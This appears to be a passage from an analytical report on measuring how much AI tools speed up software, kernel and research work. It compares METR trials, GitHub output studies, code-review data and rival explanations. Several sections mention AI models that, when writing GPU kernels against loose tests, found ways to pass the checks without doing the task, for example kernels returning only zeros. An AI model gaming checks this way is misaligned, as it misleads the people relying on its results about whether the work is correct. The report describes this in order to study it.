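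METR concludes that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its estimates are likely a lower bound. Its data give only very weak evidence of how much faster. The selection seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing developers include the most active users of AI. METR expects the selection problem to grow as models improve and is considering several new designs, including one in which everyone gets a fixed task.

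### Are the missing tasks the ones where AI helps most?

METR's lower bound assumes that AI would have helped more on the tasks that developers held back. Developers chose those tasks because they expected AI to help a lot, but METR's first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be. If the expectations did not predict the actual speedup, the missing tasks would be much like the others, and leaving them out would barely bias the estimate.

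METR's argument still works if the expectations are inaccurate, as long as they rank tasks in roughly the right order. They did in the first trial, since the slowdown shrank as the forecast gain rose and vanished in the third of tasks with the largest forecast gains.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzes the data with both groups of developers combined and also finds a speedup. It estimates that AI reduced time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and by 5% on the other tasks. The largest estimated reduction for any one developer was 25%.

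TFD gives no confidence intervals, and its one-hour cutoff was chosen partly because it showed a larger difference. An earlier attempt that used the expected saving directly gave odd results. The 12% is therefore probably too high, and even that is far below the gains some developers report for themselves.

To see how much the missing tasks might matter, TFD assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled the most favourable part of the data. The tasks expected to gain most did about 7 percentage points better than the others. Adding this to the overall 6% gives 13% for the missing tasks, and averaging 6% and 13% gives 9.5%. The same steps for the missing developers, starting from the best individual result of 25%, give about 28.5%. Averaging the two results gives 19%, which TFD reports as roughly 20%.

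This figure is useful because it leans towards a large gain and is still a speedup of only 1.25, though TFD doesn't offer it as a best guess. But it can't account for tasks unlike any in the data. If developers did hold back many tasks that take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, the true speedup would be much higher, and no reanalysis of the submitted tasks could reveal that.

### Less experienced developers and unfamiliar code

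The largest experiment on AI coding tools found gains well before METR found a slowdown. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large manufacturer, with 4,867 developers in total. Each company gave a random subset of its developers access to GitHub Copilot's code suggestions, and those developers completed 26% more tasks. The standard error is 10 percentage points, so the plausible range is about 6% to 46%. Results varied across the three experiments, according to the published version.

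According to MIT Sloan, less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it. The time account predicts this if they take longer to do the work by hand. The finding doesn't isolate the effect of familiarity with the code, because someone new to programming, someone new to a company and an expert reading an unfamiliar project are slow for different reasons.

Becker and colleagues class the developers in this experiment as experienced people working on code they knew, much like their own participants, and the AI was weaker. Familiarity therefore can't be the whole reason that one study found a gain and the other a loss. The studies measured different outcomes: one counted completed pull requests, and the other measured time per task. Developers also used the tools differently. A suggested line of code appears without a request, and the developer can accept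 or ignore it in a second or two, so the tool may save time even if its success rate is low. An agent that rewrites several files needs instructions and a careful review, so each failure wastes much more time.

More recent evidence on unfamiliar code is self-reported. Choudhuri, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, asked Microsoft developers in August 2026 whether AI let them do anything at work that they couldn't do before. In 35% of 331 answers, developers mentioned learning or understanding something faster, including finding their way around unfamiliar code. One said he could now work on a new codebase "within 30 minutes", when getting to know one used to take him several days. In 24% of answers, developers described work that had been beyond their own skill, knowledge or capacity, such as a back-end engineer building a user interface.

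These are self-reports, and the question invited positive answers. Only about 9% of the people invited replied. Still, the developers reported gains on tasks that would have taken them very long without AI, or that they would never have started. Tasks they would never have started have no human baseline to compare with.

Developers also have a hard time checking their understanding of unfamiliar code. A newcomer who gets a clear but wrong explanation of a program has little to compare it with, while a maintainer would notice the mistake immediately. The people who save the most time may therefore also miss the most errors. Choudhuri and colleagues worry that developers may end up approving work they can no longer judge, but their survey doesn't measure how often that happens.

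## How the choice of measure creates or removes an anomaly

A case may look like an anomaly only because its speedup was measured differently from that of the cases beside it. "Speedup" can mean the time saved on the work people did before AI, the time saved on the work they choose to do now, or the extra value of what they get done. Researchers who can't observe any of these often count output, such as lines of code or papers, or finished products, such as software releases. These five measures can give very different figures for the same person in the same month. People who say that AI makes them three times faster, for example, may be counting tasks they would never have done by hand, which is one reason figures on AI and productivity disagree so widely.

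### One researcher, three answers

METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) separates the three quantities that don't rely on counting output:

- Speedup on old tasks: the time the tasks you did before AI took by hand, divided by the time they would take with AI.
- Speedup on new tasks: the time the tasks you do now would take by hand, divided by the time they take with AI.
- Gain in value: how much more valuable your work is for the same hours.

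Suppose a researcher spends her 40-hour week analysing results and writing scripts for experiments. An analysis and a script each take her 4 hours by hand, and she does 5 of each. AI then cuts the time for a script to 1 hour but doesn't help with analysis. Suppose also that the value of her week is the square root of the product of the two counts, so scripts are worth nothing without analyses. Her best choice is still to spend half the week on each task, so she now does 5 analyses and 20 scripts.

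| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old tasks (5 analyses, 5 scripts) | 40 h by hand / 25 h with AI | 1.6 |
| Value | √(5 × 20) / √(5 × 5) | 2.0 |
| New tasks (5 analyses, 20 scripts) | 100 h by hand / 40 h with AI | 2.5 |

The gaps between the measures widen as AI gets better at one of the tasks. In an example from METR, one of two tasks becomes five times faster, and the gain is 67% when measured on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

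The gain in value must be between 1.6 and 2.5. With AI, the researcher could do 1.6 times as much of everything she did before. If she picks a different mix, she must think it at least as good, so the gain is at least 1.6. Without AI, she could have done 2 analyses and 8 scripts, which is her new week scaled down by a factor of 2.5. She preferred 5 of each, so her old week was worth at least as much as that smaller version. The new week is therefore worth at most 2.5 times as much as the old one.

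Cunningham and Whitfill (2026) prove this in *Formal Uplift* for any number of tasks, provided that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, the philosopher Toby Ord criticised their assumptions about value, and Cunningham and Whitfill replied that the main point holds under broader assumptions.

The argument also depends on people knowing where AI helps them. If they choose tasks based on a mistaken impression of the speedup, the order can reverse. The developers in METR's first trial were mistaken in this way.

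Task substitution, the shift towards tasks that AI has made faster, matters most when a task that took too long to be worth doing comes to take almost no time. METR calls a task a "Cadillac task" if people do it only because it now takes so little time. Cunningham and Whitfill mention that one of them started building personal apps once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. An app would have taken him months by hand, but he had built essentially none before, which suggests that they weren't worth much to him. In such cases, the speedup on new tasks can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor.

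Substitution can also happen inside a category, where it is hard to see. Tamkin and McCrory estimated that the Claude chatbot raises productivity by about 17%, reasoning that people use it for about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it makes those tasks about five times faster. METR thinks this estimate is probably too high, because the fivefold speedup comes from things people chose to ask Claude, such as translating a paragraph, and needn't apply to the rest of a translator's job.

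The same problem affects evidence for the task-property explanation. If AI makes easily checked work faster, people will do more of it, and a sample of their current AI-assisted work will contain many easily checked tasks with large speedups. The explanation could be right about every task in that sample and still greatly exaggerate how much AI has sped up the job.

### What technical workers report

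Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and PhD students. To measure speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. Three other questions measured value in different ways, such as by how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire as a replacement.

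The median answer was 3x for speed and between 1.4x and 2x for value, depending on the question. METR had predicted a higher figure for speed, because people move towards work that AI has made cheap but that doesn't matter much. Its researchers were surprised that the gap wasn't larger. They give the example of an academic who uses AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If she spends 4 hours of a 40-hour week on it and AI does nothing for the rest of her work, her speedup on new tasks is already

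0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9

although the week may be hardly more valuable than before.

METR has several reasons to doubt the size of these answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have unusual views about AI. The answers to two of the value questions should have matched but didn't. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in the earlier trial. The researchers also examined the seven people who claimed a gain of 10x or more on at least two value questions. They could inspect the public work of two, and concluded that both had overstated the gain.

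Respondents also estimated, looking back, that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. Developers in METR's first trial gave a similar estimate of their speedup at the time, but their measured speedup was 0.84, meaning AI slowed them down. If the 2026 respondents overestimated by the same proportion, the 2x they reported for March 2026 would be about 1.3x. They may well be better judges now, since the tools have improved and they have used them for longer, but nobody has checked.

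### From code to product

Records of what developers produce avoid the problem of bad memory, but then the answer depends on what one counts. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. They compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, and measured the difference 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

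| What they counted | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The cumulative gain, including agents that work unsupervised, is 180% for commits and 30% for releases, the packaged versions that users install. Demirer and colleagues also examined four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps rose, most sharply in Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But people didn't use new apps any more than before in the first three months after launch.

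Demirer and colleagues accept that AI could inflate the count of lines by writing longer code, but point out that longer code doesn't in itself increase the number of commits or releases. People may also adopt new tools when they are about to be busy. To test that, the researchers ran the same comparison on Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Some of the gain in commits with AI may therefore reflect busy periods, though probably not most of it.

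The paper attributes the decline from lines to releases to human work that AI hasn't sped up, such as reviewing code and deciding what to ship. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, muratbuffalo (2026) objects that software isn't made on a conveyor belt, and that a single commit routinely changes fifty files. The blogger still finds the sequence useful because it shows where people slow the work down.

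A project that publishes a new version every month will still do so if its developers get twice as much done, but each version will contain more. So the 30% increase in releases could understate the gain in finished work, just as the 741% increase in lines of code surely overstates it. The release figure also covers only the minority of developers who were already publishing releases.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses measures that come closer to finished work. It compares firms that adopted AI tools early with firms that adopted later or not at all, using data on about 700,000 workers at 718 firms. After a firm adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. But the number of completed issues, the units of work that teams track in planning software such as Jira, didn't change significantly, and neither did the number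 of completed projects. The data rule out a rise of more than 12%.

An issue counts as complete only when its code is in use, so this measure is much stricter than counting pull requests. Chen and Stratton also predicted how long an engineer would need for each issue and found no sign that issues had become bigger. A true gain of 10% from agents would still fit the data, and because the comparison is between whole firms, it averages over engineers who hardly used the tools.

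### The review bottleneck

Chen and Stratton attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and received more comments, and more of the changes needed revision.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from a single company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told several hundred engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. By April 2026, the average had risen from 21.2 a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09, which also reflects everything else that changed in the company. Comparing developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month gives a factor of 1.46, which He and colleagues prefer. Two other methods put the average gain after adoption at 14% to 18%, and neither result is significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these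 methods understate a gain that grows as people use the tools more.

The company's pull requests more than tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers made up for the decline, and their coverage rose from 19% to 84%.

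A pull request merged in April 2026 had therefore met a different standard for acceptance than one merged in early 2025, but both are counted equally. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later undid, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The added changes were also larger, and mostly new features and bug fixes, so engineers weren't just splitting their work to reach the target. But none of these findings measure the value of the extra code.

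As with papers, the author's speedup can leave out other people's time. Suppose a change takes its author 4 hours and its reviewer 1 hour. With AI, the author needs 2 hours, but the reviewer needs 1.5 because the change is longer and its author knows it less well. The author's speedup is 2, while the combined speedup is 5 / 3.5, or about 1.4.

Some groups avoid this bottleneck because they hardly review at all. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79% of merged pull requests written by a person with AI in open-source projects got no review or comment from anyone else. They also closed faster than other pull requests. Timing those projects would show a larger speedup than timing a company that requires review, even if the code were identical.

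*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) is the closest evidence for ML itself. It covers the public code of 224 organisations that develop AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without visible AI use throughout the period, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with visible AI use. This gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, so a few prolific people probably account for it. Reviewers wrote fewer comments per thousand lines over time on both kinds of pull request. Most of these organisations' research code is internal, and their public code may not be typical of their internal work.

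### From lines of code to research

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to work out what a count of code says about ML research. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumes that researchers spent half their time coding before AI, that AI helps with nothing else, and that the value of research is the square root of code times other work. The gain in a researcher's output is then

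8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

He found that the answer barely changes with how easily code and other work can substitute for each other. The quality of the code matters more. If AI writes 1.83 times as many lines for the same result, his rough estimate from METR's first trial, the real increase in code is only 4.4 times. In a version of the model where AI helps less with high-stakes code, the researcher's gain is then about 1.8 to 2.1. It would be lower still if much of the new code is barely useful, such as an interface for a tool that nobody needed. His central guess is 2.5, and he says others at METR disagree with him.

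A company's progress depends on computing power as well as its researchers' output. Kwa cites an argument by Ryan Greenblatt that overall progress might rise roughly as the 0.55th power of the speedup in labour, which would turn 2.8x into about 1.8x. For the same quarter at Anthropic, the gain from AI is therefore 8x in lines of code, 2.8x in research output per person and, on Greenblatt's assumption, about 1.8x in the pace of progress.

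### Putting the three cases on the same footing

The three awkward cases come from studies that measured different things, so their headline numbers can't be ranked.

| Case | Typical result | What the number compares | Fair comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | 1.49x | Running times of two programs | Other kernels against the same reference program |
| Papers | +7% to +72% | Papers per author, with and without AI | Counts of code changes per developer |
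| Familiar code | 19% longer | Working hours on tasks listed in advance | Forecasts or other timings of the same tasks |

METR published both an average "speedup" of 1.8x on KernelBench and a 19% slowdown for developers using AI tools. These results don't conflict, because the first measures how much faster the code ran and the second compares how long developers worked.

Comparing kernel work with the developer trial would require timing engineers as they try to reach the same runtime gain with and without AI. Google's claim that AlphaEvolve cut such work from weeks to days is about the closest evidence available. So the apparent contrast between large kernel speedups and slow developers mostly disappears. The quality problem remains, since a kernel that returns only zeros is worthless however its development time is measured.

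Papers are easier to compare with code, because both sets of studies count output per person. Posting a preprint is roughly like opening a pull request, and getting an article into a journal is like having one merged. Estimated gains for arXiv preprints run from a cautious 7% to a disputed 36%. For pull requests, Chen and Stratton found 23% and He and colleagues 46%. The task-property explanation predicts a much larger gain for code, which people can test, than for papers, which they mostly can't, but these counts don't show that difference. They can't show that the gains are equal either, because the studies cover different years and tools and identify AI users in different ways.

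The comparison looks worse for the explanation at the next stage, where social scientists who wrote with AI published 72% more journal articles in 2025, while agents raised completed issues by at most 12%. But code has to work with the rest of a product before a team can close the issue, whereas a journal can publish an article whose main claim is false. For papers, the equivalent of app usage would be whether other researchers rely on the extra results, and it is too early to measure that. The rise in papers is therefore an anomaly when measured by count, but it is not yet known whether it is one when measured by time or value.

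Of these anomalies, the slowdown among experienced developers depends least on the choice of measure. Economists and ML experts forecast a speedup of about 1.6, and the trial measured 0.84 for the same quantity, hours on the same kind of task. Task substitution doesn't explain the gap either, since METR reports that developers in early 2025 didn't seem to change which tasks they did because of AI.

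Measuring lines of code per hour could have hidden the slowdown. When the developers could use AI, they took 19% longer but wrote 47% more code per forecast hour. Dividing 1.47 by 1.19 gives 24% more lines per hour worked, which a company could have reported as a productivity gain. The difference in code may have been due to chance, but a manager looking at a dashboard would have had no way to tell.

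He and colleagues' data offer a partial check, with later tools and a single measure. After adopting AI, developers produced 44% more pull requests in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12% more in older ones. The result for older code is a small gain, not a slowdown, and it could be due to chance. No one has reported that the older code is slower to test, but it does use older technology, which could matter as much as its age. Both figures count the same thing in the same company, so the choice of measure can't explain the gap between old and new code.

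In METR's second trial, developers held back some tasks, such as those that take 2 hours with AI and 20 by hand. If they would have done these tasks without AI, leaving them out understates the speedup on old tasks. If they would never have spent 20 hours on them, the tasks belong only in the speedup on new tasks, and leaving them out hides little of value. METR says the tasks in its trials probably fall somewhere between the work people would choose without AI and the work they choose with it. To find out which case applies, someone would have to ask the developers which of the withheld tasks they would have done by hand.

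## Rival explanations and how each fares on the three cases

A better choice of measure doesn't explain why experienced developers lost time on well-tested code, or why so many fast kernels turned out to be wrong. Four other explanations compete with easy checking and fast feedback, and each concerns a different part of the time account from the first section. If we add up the time for specifying, waiting and checking and call it overhead, the account becomes

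speedup = 1 / (overhead ÷ time by hand + chance of failure)

With 30 minutes of overhead, 40 minutes by hand and a 50% chance of failure, this gives 1 / (0.75 + 0.5) = 0.8, the maintainer's slowdown in the earlier example. The original explanation is mostly about the checking part of the overhead. The rivals are:

- Human baseline: the less time a person needs for a task without AI, the less AI can save.
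- Skill from training: AI saves more on tasks the model does well, either because its training data held many examples to imitate or because the company that built it chose to have it practise them.
- Novelty and unwritten context: AI saves less when more of the task depends on things the model can't infer from its training or from anything it can read.
- Acceptance bar: the higher the standard a result must meet before someone will use it, the less AI saves.

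In the table, "fit" means the explanation would have led people to expect the result, "misfit" means it would have led them to expect the opposite, and "silent" means it implies neither.

| Explanation | Kernels: many fast results were wrong | Papers: output rose | Familiar code: 19% slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy checking and fast feedback | Misfit | Misfit | Misfit |
| Human baseline | Silent | Fit | Fit |
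| Skill from training | Fit | Fit | Misfit |
| Novelty and unwritten context | Misfit | Misfit | Fit |
| Acceptance bar | Silent | Fit | Fit |

The misfits in the first row are the three anomalies. Counting misfits would be a poor way to choose between the explanations, because an explanation can avoid them by predicting very little.

### The human baseline

If a task takes longer by hand, the first term of the formula shrinks but the second doesn't. So at a 50% success rate, the speedup stays below 2 no matter how slow the person is.

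The human-baseline explanation is that AI saves more time on work that people do slowly without it. It predicts large savings on kernels, which take specialists weeks. It also predicts that people who write English slowly will gain most on papers, which fits the preprint data. It predicts little gain or a loss when people work on code they already know.

METR's first trial provides direct but weak support, because the slowdown was larger on tasks the developers knew well. Becker and colleagues collected the familiarity ratings before random assignment, so the outcome can't have influenced the ratings.

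The baseline doesn't explain false kernels, because a kernel that returns only zeros passes a loose test whether a real one takes an hour or a month to write. It also can't explain the change between METR's two trials. The first found that AI slowed developers down, but those who returned for the second seemed to save time with it, although they presumably knew their projects as well as before. Both estimates are uncertain, but something other than the baseline probably changed.

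### What the model learned in training

Karpathy's 2025 essay treated verifiability as the best predictor of what AI would take over. He revised this in April 2026 at a conference for founders, described in the investment firm Sequoia's *AI Ascent 2026* (2026). In his edited transcript, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), he attributes the uneven abilities of AI models to some combination of "verifiable" and "labs care". He says AI companies build more practice environments for skills that are worth more money, such as coding.

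Karpathy's other example is chess. Models became much better at it between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and he attributes this to a large amount of chess data that someone at OpenAI added to the training mix. Chess games were just as easy to score before, so verifiability can't explain the improvement. But GPT-4 was also better at most other things, and Karpathy gives no source for the extra data, saying only that he thinks it is public information.

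The same post contains a "rough formula":

capability spike ≈ verifiability × training attention × data coverage × economic value

The formula comes from a summary that Karpathy had an AI model write and labels as AI-generated, and it does not appear in the talk. If the multiplication is taken literally, a task that scores zero on any factor gets no spike. The factors also overlap, because companies choose what to train on partly for its economic value and can use reinforcement learning only where they can score the attempts.

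The model's skill explains the false kernels reasonably well. In early 2025, models had seen few kernels, and a weak model that tries many times against a loose check will mostly find ways to pass it without doing the task. When Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger starting model, the cheating decreased. Skill is also consistent with the rise in papers, because training data contains a great deal of prose to imitate.

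Karpathy's four-factor explanation fails on familiar code. Code does well on all four factors, so maintaining open-source software should have shown one of the largest speedups. A defender could reply that companies trained models to write code that runs, whereas maintainers also want code that is simple and consistent with the rest of the project. Karpathy complains that AI code is often bloated and brittle even when it works, and he suspects that training has no reward for good style, or an inadequate one. He repeatedly failed to get a model to simplify microGPT, his deliberately tiny program for training a language model. The developers in METR's study had made similar complaints a year earlier.

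This reply may be right, but it makes the explanation hard to test. Outsiders learn what a company trained on mainly from what its models do well, so they can easily assume it neglected whatever the models do badly. Checkability is easier to rate because anyone can examine a test suite. The skill explanation has the advantage that skill changes quickly, so it can account for the returning developers' improvement within a year.

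### Novelty and unwritten context

In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Jacky Liang turns the third rival into a model. A task consists of E small decisions. For a share ν (the Greek letter nu) of them, which Liang calls novel, the AI agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. The person's total effort is then

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

The three constants are the effort per decision spent verifying output, correcting errors and dividing the task into pieces. Someone working alone spends one unit of effort per decision, so the speedup is 1 divided by the sum in brackets.

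Liang simulates an agent that gets 95% of routine decisions right but only 30% of novel ones. Specifying a novel decision takes one unit of effort, verifying any decision takes 0.05, and correcting an error takes 2. If 30 of 100 decisions are novel, the person spends 84 units in total, with 30 on specifying, 5 on verifying and 49 on correcting about 24.5 errors.

| Novel decisions | Effort per 100 decisions | Speedup |
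|---|---|---|
| 10% | 38 | 2.6 |
| 30% | 84 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 199 | 0.5 |

The model rests on five assumptions:

- Decisions are roughly independent, and each needs a fixed amount of instruction.
- Each decision is either novel or routine.
- Verifying takes effort in proportion to the amount of output.
- The person knows in advance what they want.
- The agent doesn't learn during the task.

Liang discusses what happens when each one fails. For example, a single high-level instruction can settle many decisions, and a test suite can reduce verification effort to a fixed amount. In exploratory research, people find out what they want only by seeing partial results, which Liang thinks makes the bottleneck worse.

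The paper's central claim is that human effort either grows in proportion to task size or stays constant, with nothing in between. Better agents reduce the effort per decision but don't change this pattern. As Liang acknowledges, the proportional growth is mostly built into the assumptions, and the simulations only show that the conclusions follow from them. Liang considers the lack of anything in between the prediction most likely to be wrong.

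The paper is also inconsistent about verifiability, which matters for comparing the rivals. The text argues that easy checking can't reduce the effort of specifying novel decisions. But one of its formulas, where v is verifiability from 0 to 1, does exactly that:

H / E = ν × (1 − 0.8v) + 0.05 × (1 − v) + 0.02

For entirely novel work with perfect checking, the formula gives 0.22, a speedup of about 4.5 times. But according to the text, just specifying the work would take as much effort as doing it by hand, so there would be no speedup.

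Liang explains METR's slowdown by arguing that the tasks must have been novel to the agent, but nobody has measured ν, the share of decisions that are novel. With the simulation's settings, a 19% slowdown requires 45% of decisions to be novel. If the agent catches 80% of its own errors, as a good test suite might allow, the required share rises to 89%. Without a measurement of ν, the model is consistent with the slowdown but cannot predict it.

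Liang also cites benchmark results in which agents solved 65–75% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of short software tasks, but only 19–21% of those in SWE-EVO. However, the SWE-EVO tasks also involve changes to several files, so their size could explain the gap as well as their novelty.

A task can be familiar to the developer but new to the model. AI slowed METR's developers most on tasks they knew well, but the model had never seen their projects' conventions and may have found those tasks unfamiliar. Becker and colleagues list unwritten knowledge of the project as a factor that both makes the developer faster and makes the AI worse. Evidence on project age is mixed. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output more in newer code, but in METR's second trial, new developers, recruited partly from smaller and younger projects, seemed to gain less than returning ones.

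This explanation fits kernels poorly. Liang expects people to have little to do when the goal is fully specified and a machine can check whether it has been met, as in chip design optimisation. Kernel writing looked like that kind of task until people found that they also wanted kernels to read their input, work on other shapes and not call PyTorch. Liang allows for hidden preferences that surface during the work. These would put kernels in a more demanding category, but nobody classified kernels that way beforehand.

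Papers don't fit the explanation because Liang lists writing among the tasks that resist automation however capable the agent is, and places frontier research where AI helps least. The rise in output looks less surprising if the author supplies the results, which are the novel part, and the model only writes them up. As with kernels, the explanation works once someone divides the task differently.

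### The acceptance bar

An AI draft may pass a project's tests but lack the documentation its maintainers require, so it counts as a success only under a low bar. A higher bar can also increase the overhead, because a stricter reader checks more and has to explain more in advance.

A lower bar also saves time for people working without AI, so its effect on the speedup is easy to overstate. Suppose a change takes 40 minutes by hand to the full standard, with 30 minutes of AI overhead and a 50% success rate. The time with AI is 30 + 0.5 × 40 = 50 minutes, a speedup of 0.8. If passing the tests is enough, the change takes 25 minutes by hand, the overhead falls to 20 minutes and the success rate rises to 80%. The time with AI is then 20 + 0.2 × 25 = 25 minutes, a speedup of 1.0. Someone who compares those 25 minutes with the original 40 would report a speedup of 1.6, but all of that gain comes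 from the lower standard.

METR's trial avoided this error because the same reviewers and project rules applied with and without AI. A high bar can therefore explain the slowdown only if the AI had more trouble meeting it than the developers did. This is plausible, since the developers had spent years learning what their projects accept. But in that case the bar's effect depends on the model's skill and the unwritten context, so it isn't a completely separate cause.

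For papers, the bar explanation predicts larger gains for preprints, which need no reviewer's approval, than for journal articles. Figures from similar years fit this prediction. Output on SSRN, the social science preprint site, rose by about 60% in data that end in mid-2024, while the gain in journal articles was 19% in 2023 and 42% in 2024. Social scientists who wrote with AI published 72% more articles in 2025, but the SSRN data don't cover that year. The evidence for the prediction is weak, because the dating problem inflates the preprint figure and articles take months to appear.

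The bar doesn't explain the false kernels. The Sakana AI researchers wanted correct kernels from the beginning, and the benchmark stated that standard, but the test didn't enforce it, so the problem was the test's soundness.

### Were kernels ever easy to check?

Defenders of the original explanation can account for two of the three cases that don't fit it by changing how verifiable they rate them. They can say that kernels weren't verifiable, because the checks were unsound, and that papers were verifiable, because authors could check their own wording.

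This can reasonably be called a refinement, because Wei lists low noise among his general conditions for easy verification, without reference to kernels. Anyone can also measure noise without knowing how much time AI saved, as Sarkar did by testing deliberately faulty kernels.

There are also independent reasons to separate who does the checking. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines two kinds of measurability. The first is the share of tasks for which people can turn the goal into a score at a low enough cost for automation to beat a human wage. The second is the share for which a human expert can judge the outcome quickly enough, and for less than the result is worth. A kernel benchmark can be easy to measure in the first sense and hard in the second, while a paper's wording is hard to measure in the first sense and easy in the second, as long as the expert is the author.

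The refinement is more than an excuse because it also makes new predictions that can be tested. For example, people who use AI to write up someone else's results should save less time than people who write up their own, because they can't check the draft from memory. Nobody seems to have tested this.

The first objection to this defense is that its two corrections change the standard for checking in opposite directions. The defender requires a kernel check to catch errors on every input, but for papers accepts an author's quick look at the wording and ignores whether the claims are true. If the strict standard applies to both, papers are hard to check again, and the rise in output still doesn't fit the explanation. Under the lenient standard, kernels were easy to check, since their makers ran their own check and were satisfied.

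By 2025, social scientists in coding-intensive fields had gained at least as much as those in writing-intensive ones. This weakens the defense that AI helped only with the wording, which an author can check quickly and reliably. That defense is consistent with the explanation, but it requires most of the gain to come from wording.

An author's quick check also leaves the harder checking to reviewers. In a blog post that discusses AI-written papers, computer scientist Martin Monperrus gives the rule "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". If "verifiable" means that everyone who has to rely on a result can verify it, papers are not verifiable.

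Familiar code is the hardest case for this defence, which judges verifiability by who does the checking. An author can check her paper's wording quickly because she knows the material. A maintainer knows his project just as well and can also run the tests, so by that standard he should be among those who gain most from AI. Yet maintainers lost time in early 2025, and METR's recordings show that they spent too little time reviewing and waiting to account for the loss. To explain why an author gains time and a maintainer loses it, the defender has to add another factor, such as how fast each works by hand or how good the model is at prose and at code.

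So the defence is a real refinement for kernels and a plausible but untested one for papers. It doesn't help with familiar code.

### Rating tasks before timing them

To avoid circularity, any version of the explanation has to follow the first section's rule of rating a task before seeing how well AI does on it. People could easily break that rule because, as Karpathy says in his 2026 talk, "almost everything can be made verifiable to some extent", even writing, with a panel of LLM judges. He adds that the real question is how easily a task can be made verifiable, which researchers can measure in advance.

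To do so, they would first specify the part of the task, who checks it and the standard it must meet. They would then record how long checking takes compared with doing the work by hand, how long one feedback round takes, and how many deliberately wrong answers the check rejects. They would time people working with and without AI only after taking these measurements. The wrong answers should include some found by automated search, because a test that catches a programmer's honest mistakes may still accept wrong answers from a search that keeps whatever passes.

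The ratings would also need dates because, as Wei points out, people can make a task easier to check, for instance by writing an answer key for a mathematics problem or test cases for a programming exercise. Kernel writing was harder to check in February 2025 than after researchers had built better tests.

*What Jobs Can AI Learn* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) is the largest attempt to rate tasks without using measured speedups. An AI model assessed 17,951 tasks from O*NET, a US database of occupations. It gave zero to tasks that require physical work, about 44% of the total, and scored the others from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how objectively someone can verify the result, how often feedback arrives, and how easily software can simulate the setting. The average of the eight scores measures how feasible it would be to train AI on the task by reinforcement learning,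 so it is more relevant to the training claim than to the use claim.

Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink then compared their index with older ratings of whether an LLM could halve the time a task takes without loss of quality. Across all work, the two agree closely, mainly because physical tasks score low on both. For digital tasks, the correlation between occupations' scores was 0.55 when the older ratings counted only what an LLM can do by itself. It fell to 0.38 and then to about zero as the ratings gave more credit for additional software. With ratings from human judges, it was −0.10.

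The two sets of ratings disagree mostly about knowledge and creative work, such as research, editing and writing, where an LLM saves time but the output is hard to verify. This resembles the paper-writing anomaly, but across the whole economy. Neither set contains a measured speedup, so the comparison shows only that two kinds of judgment disagree.

The index is also somewhat circular. Under its instructions, the AI rater considers methods that might become available within five years, including AI judges, so expectations about AI affect the task ratings. Two other AI models gave similar scores, but they may share those expectations. The ratings also can't separate easy checking from fast feedback, because a single underlying factor accounts for 69% of the variation across the eight features, and verification and feedback contribute most to it.

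### Three meanings of "most weight"

The effect of each factor depends on the values of the others. The invented cases below show the speedup before and after various changes. The paper row uses the earlier example of establishing a paper's claims, but with a better model that succeeds 80% of the time.

| Case | Start | Checking takes half as long | Success rate rises to 90% | Both | Person takes twice as long by hand |
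|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix by a maintainer (40 min by hand; 10 specifying, 5 waiting, 15 checking; 50% success) | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| Kernel by a specialist (40 h by hand; 2 specifying, 1 waiting, 1 checking; 50% success) | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| Claims of a paper (140 h by hand; 15 specifying, 5 waiting, 60 checking; 80% success) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.1 |

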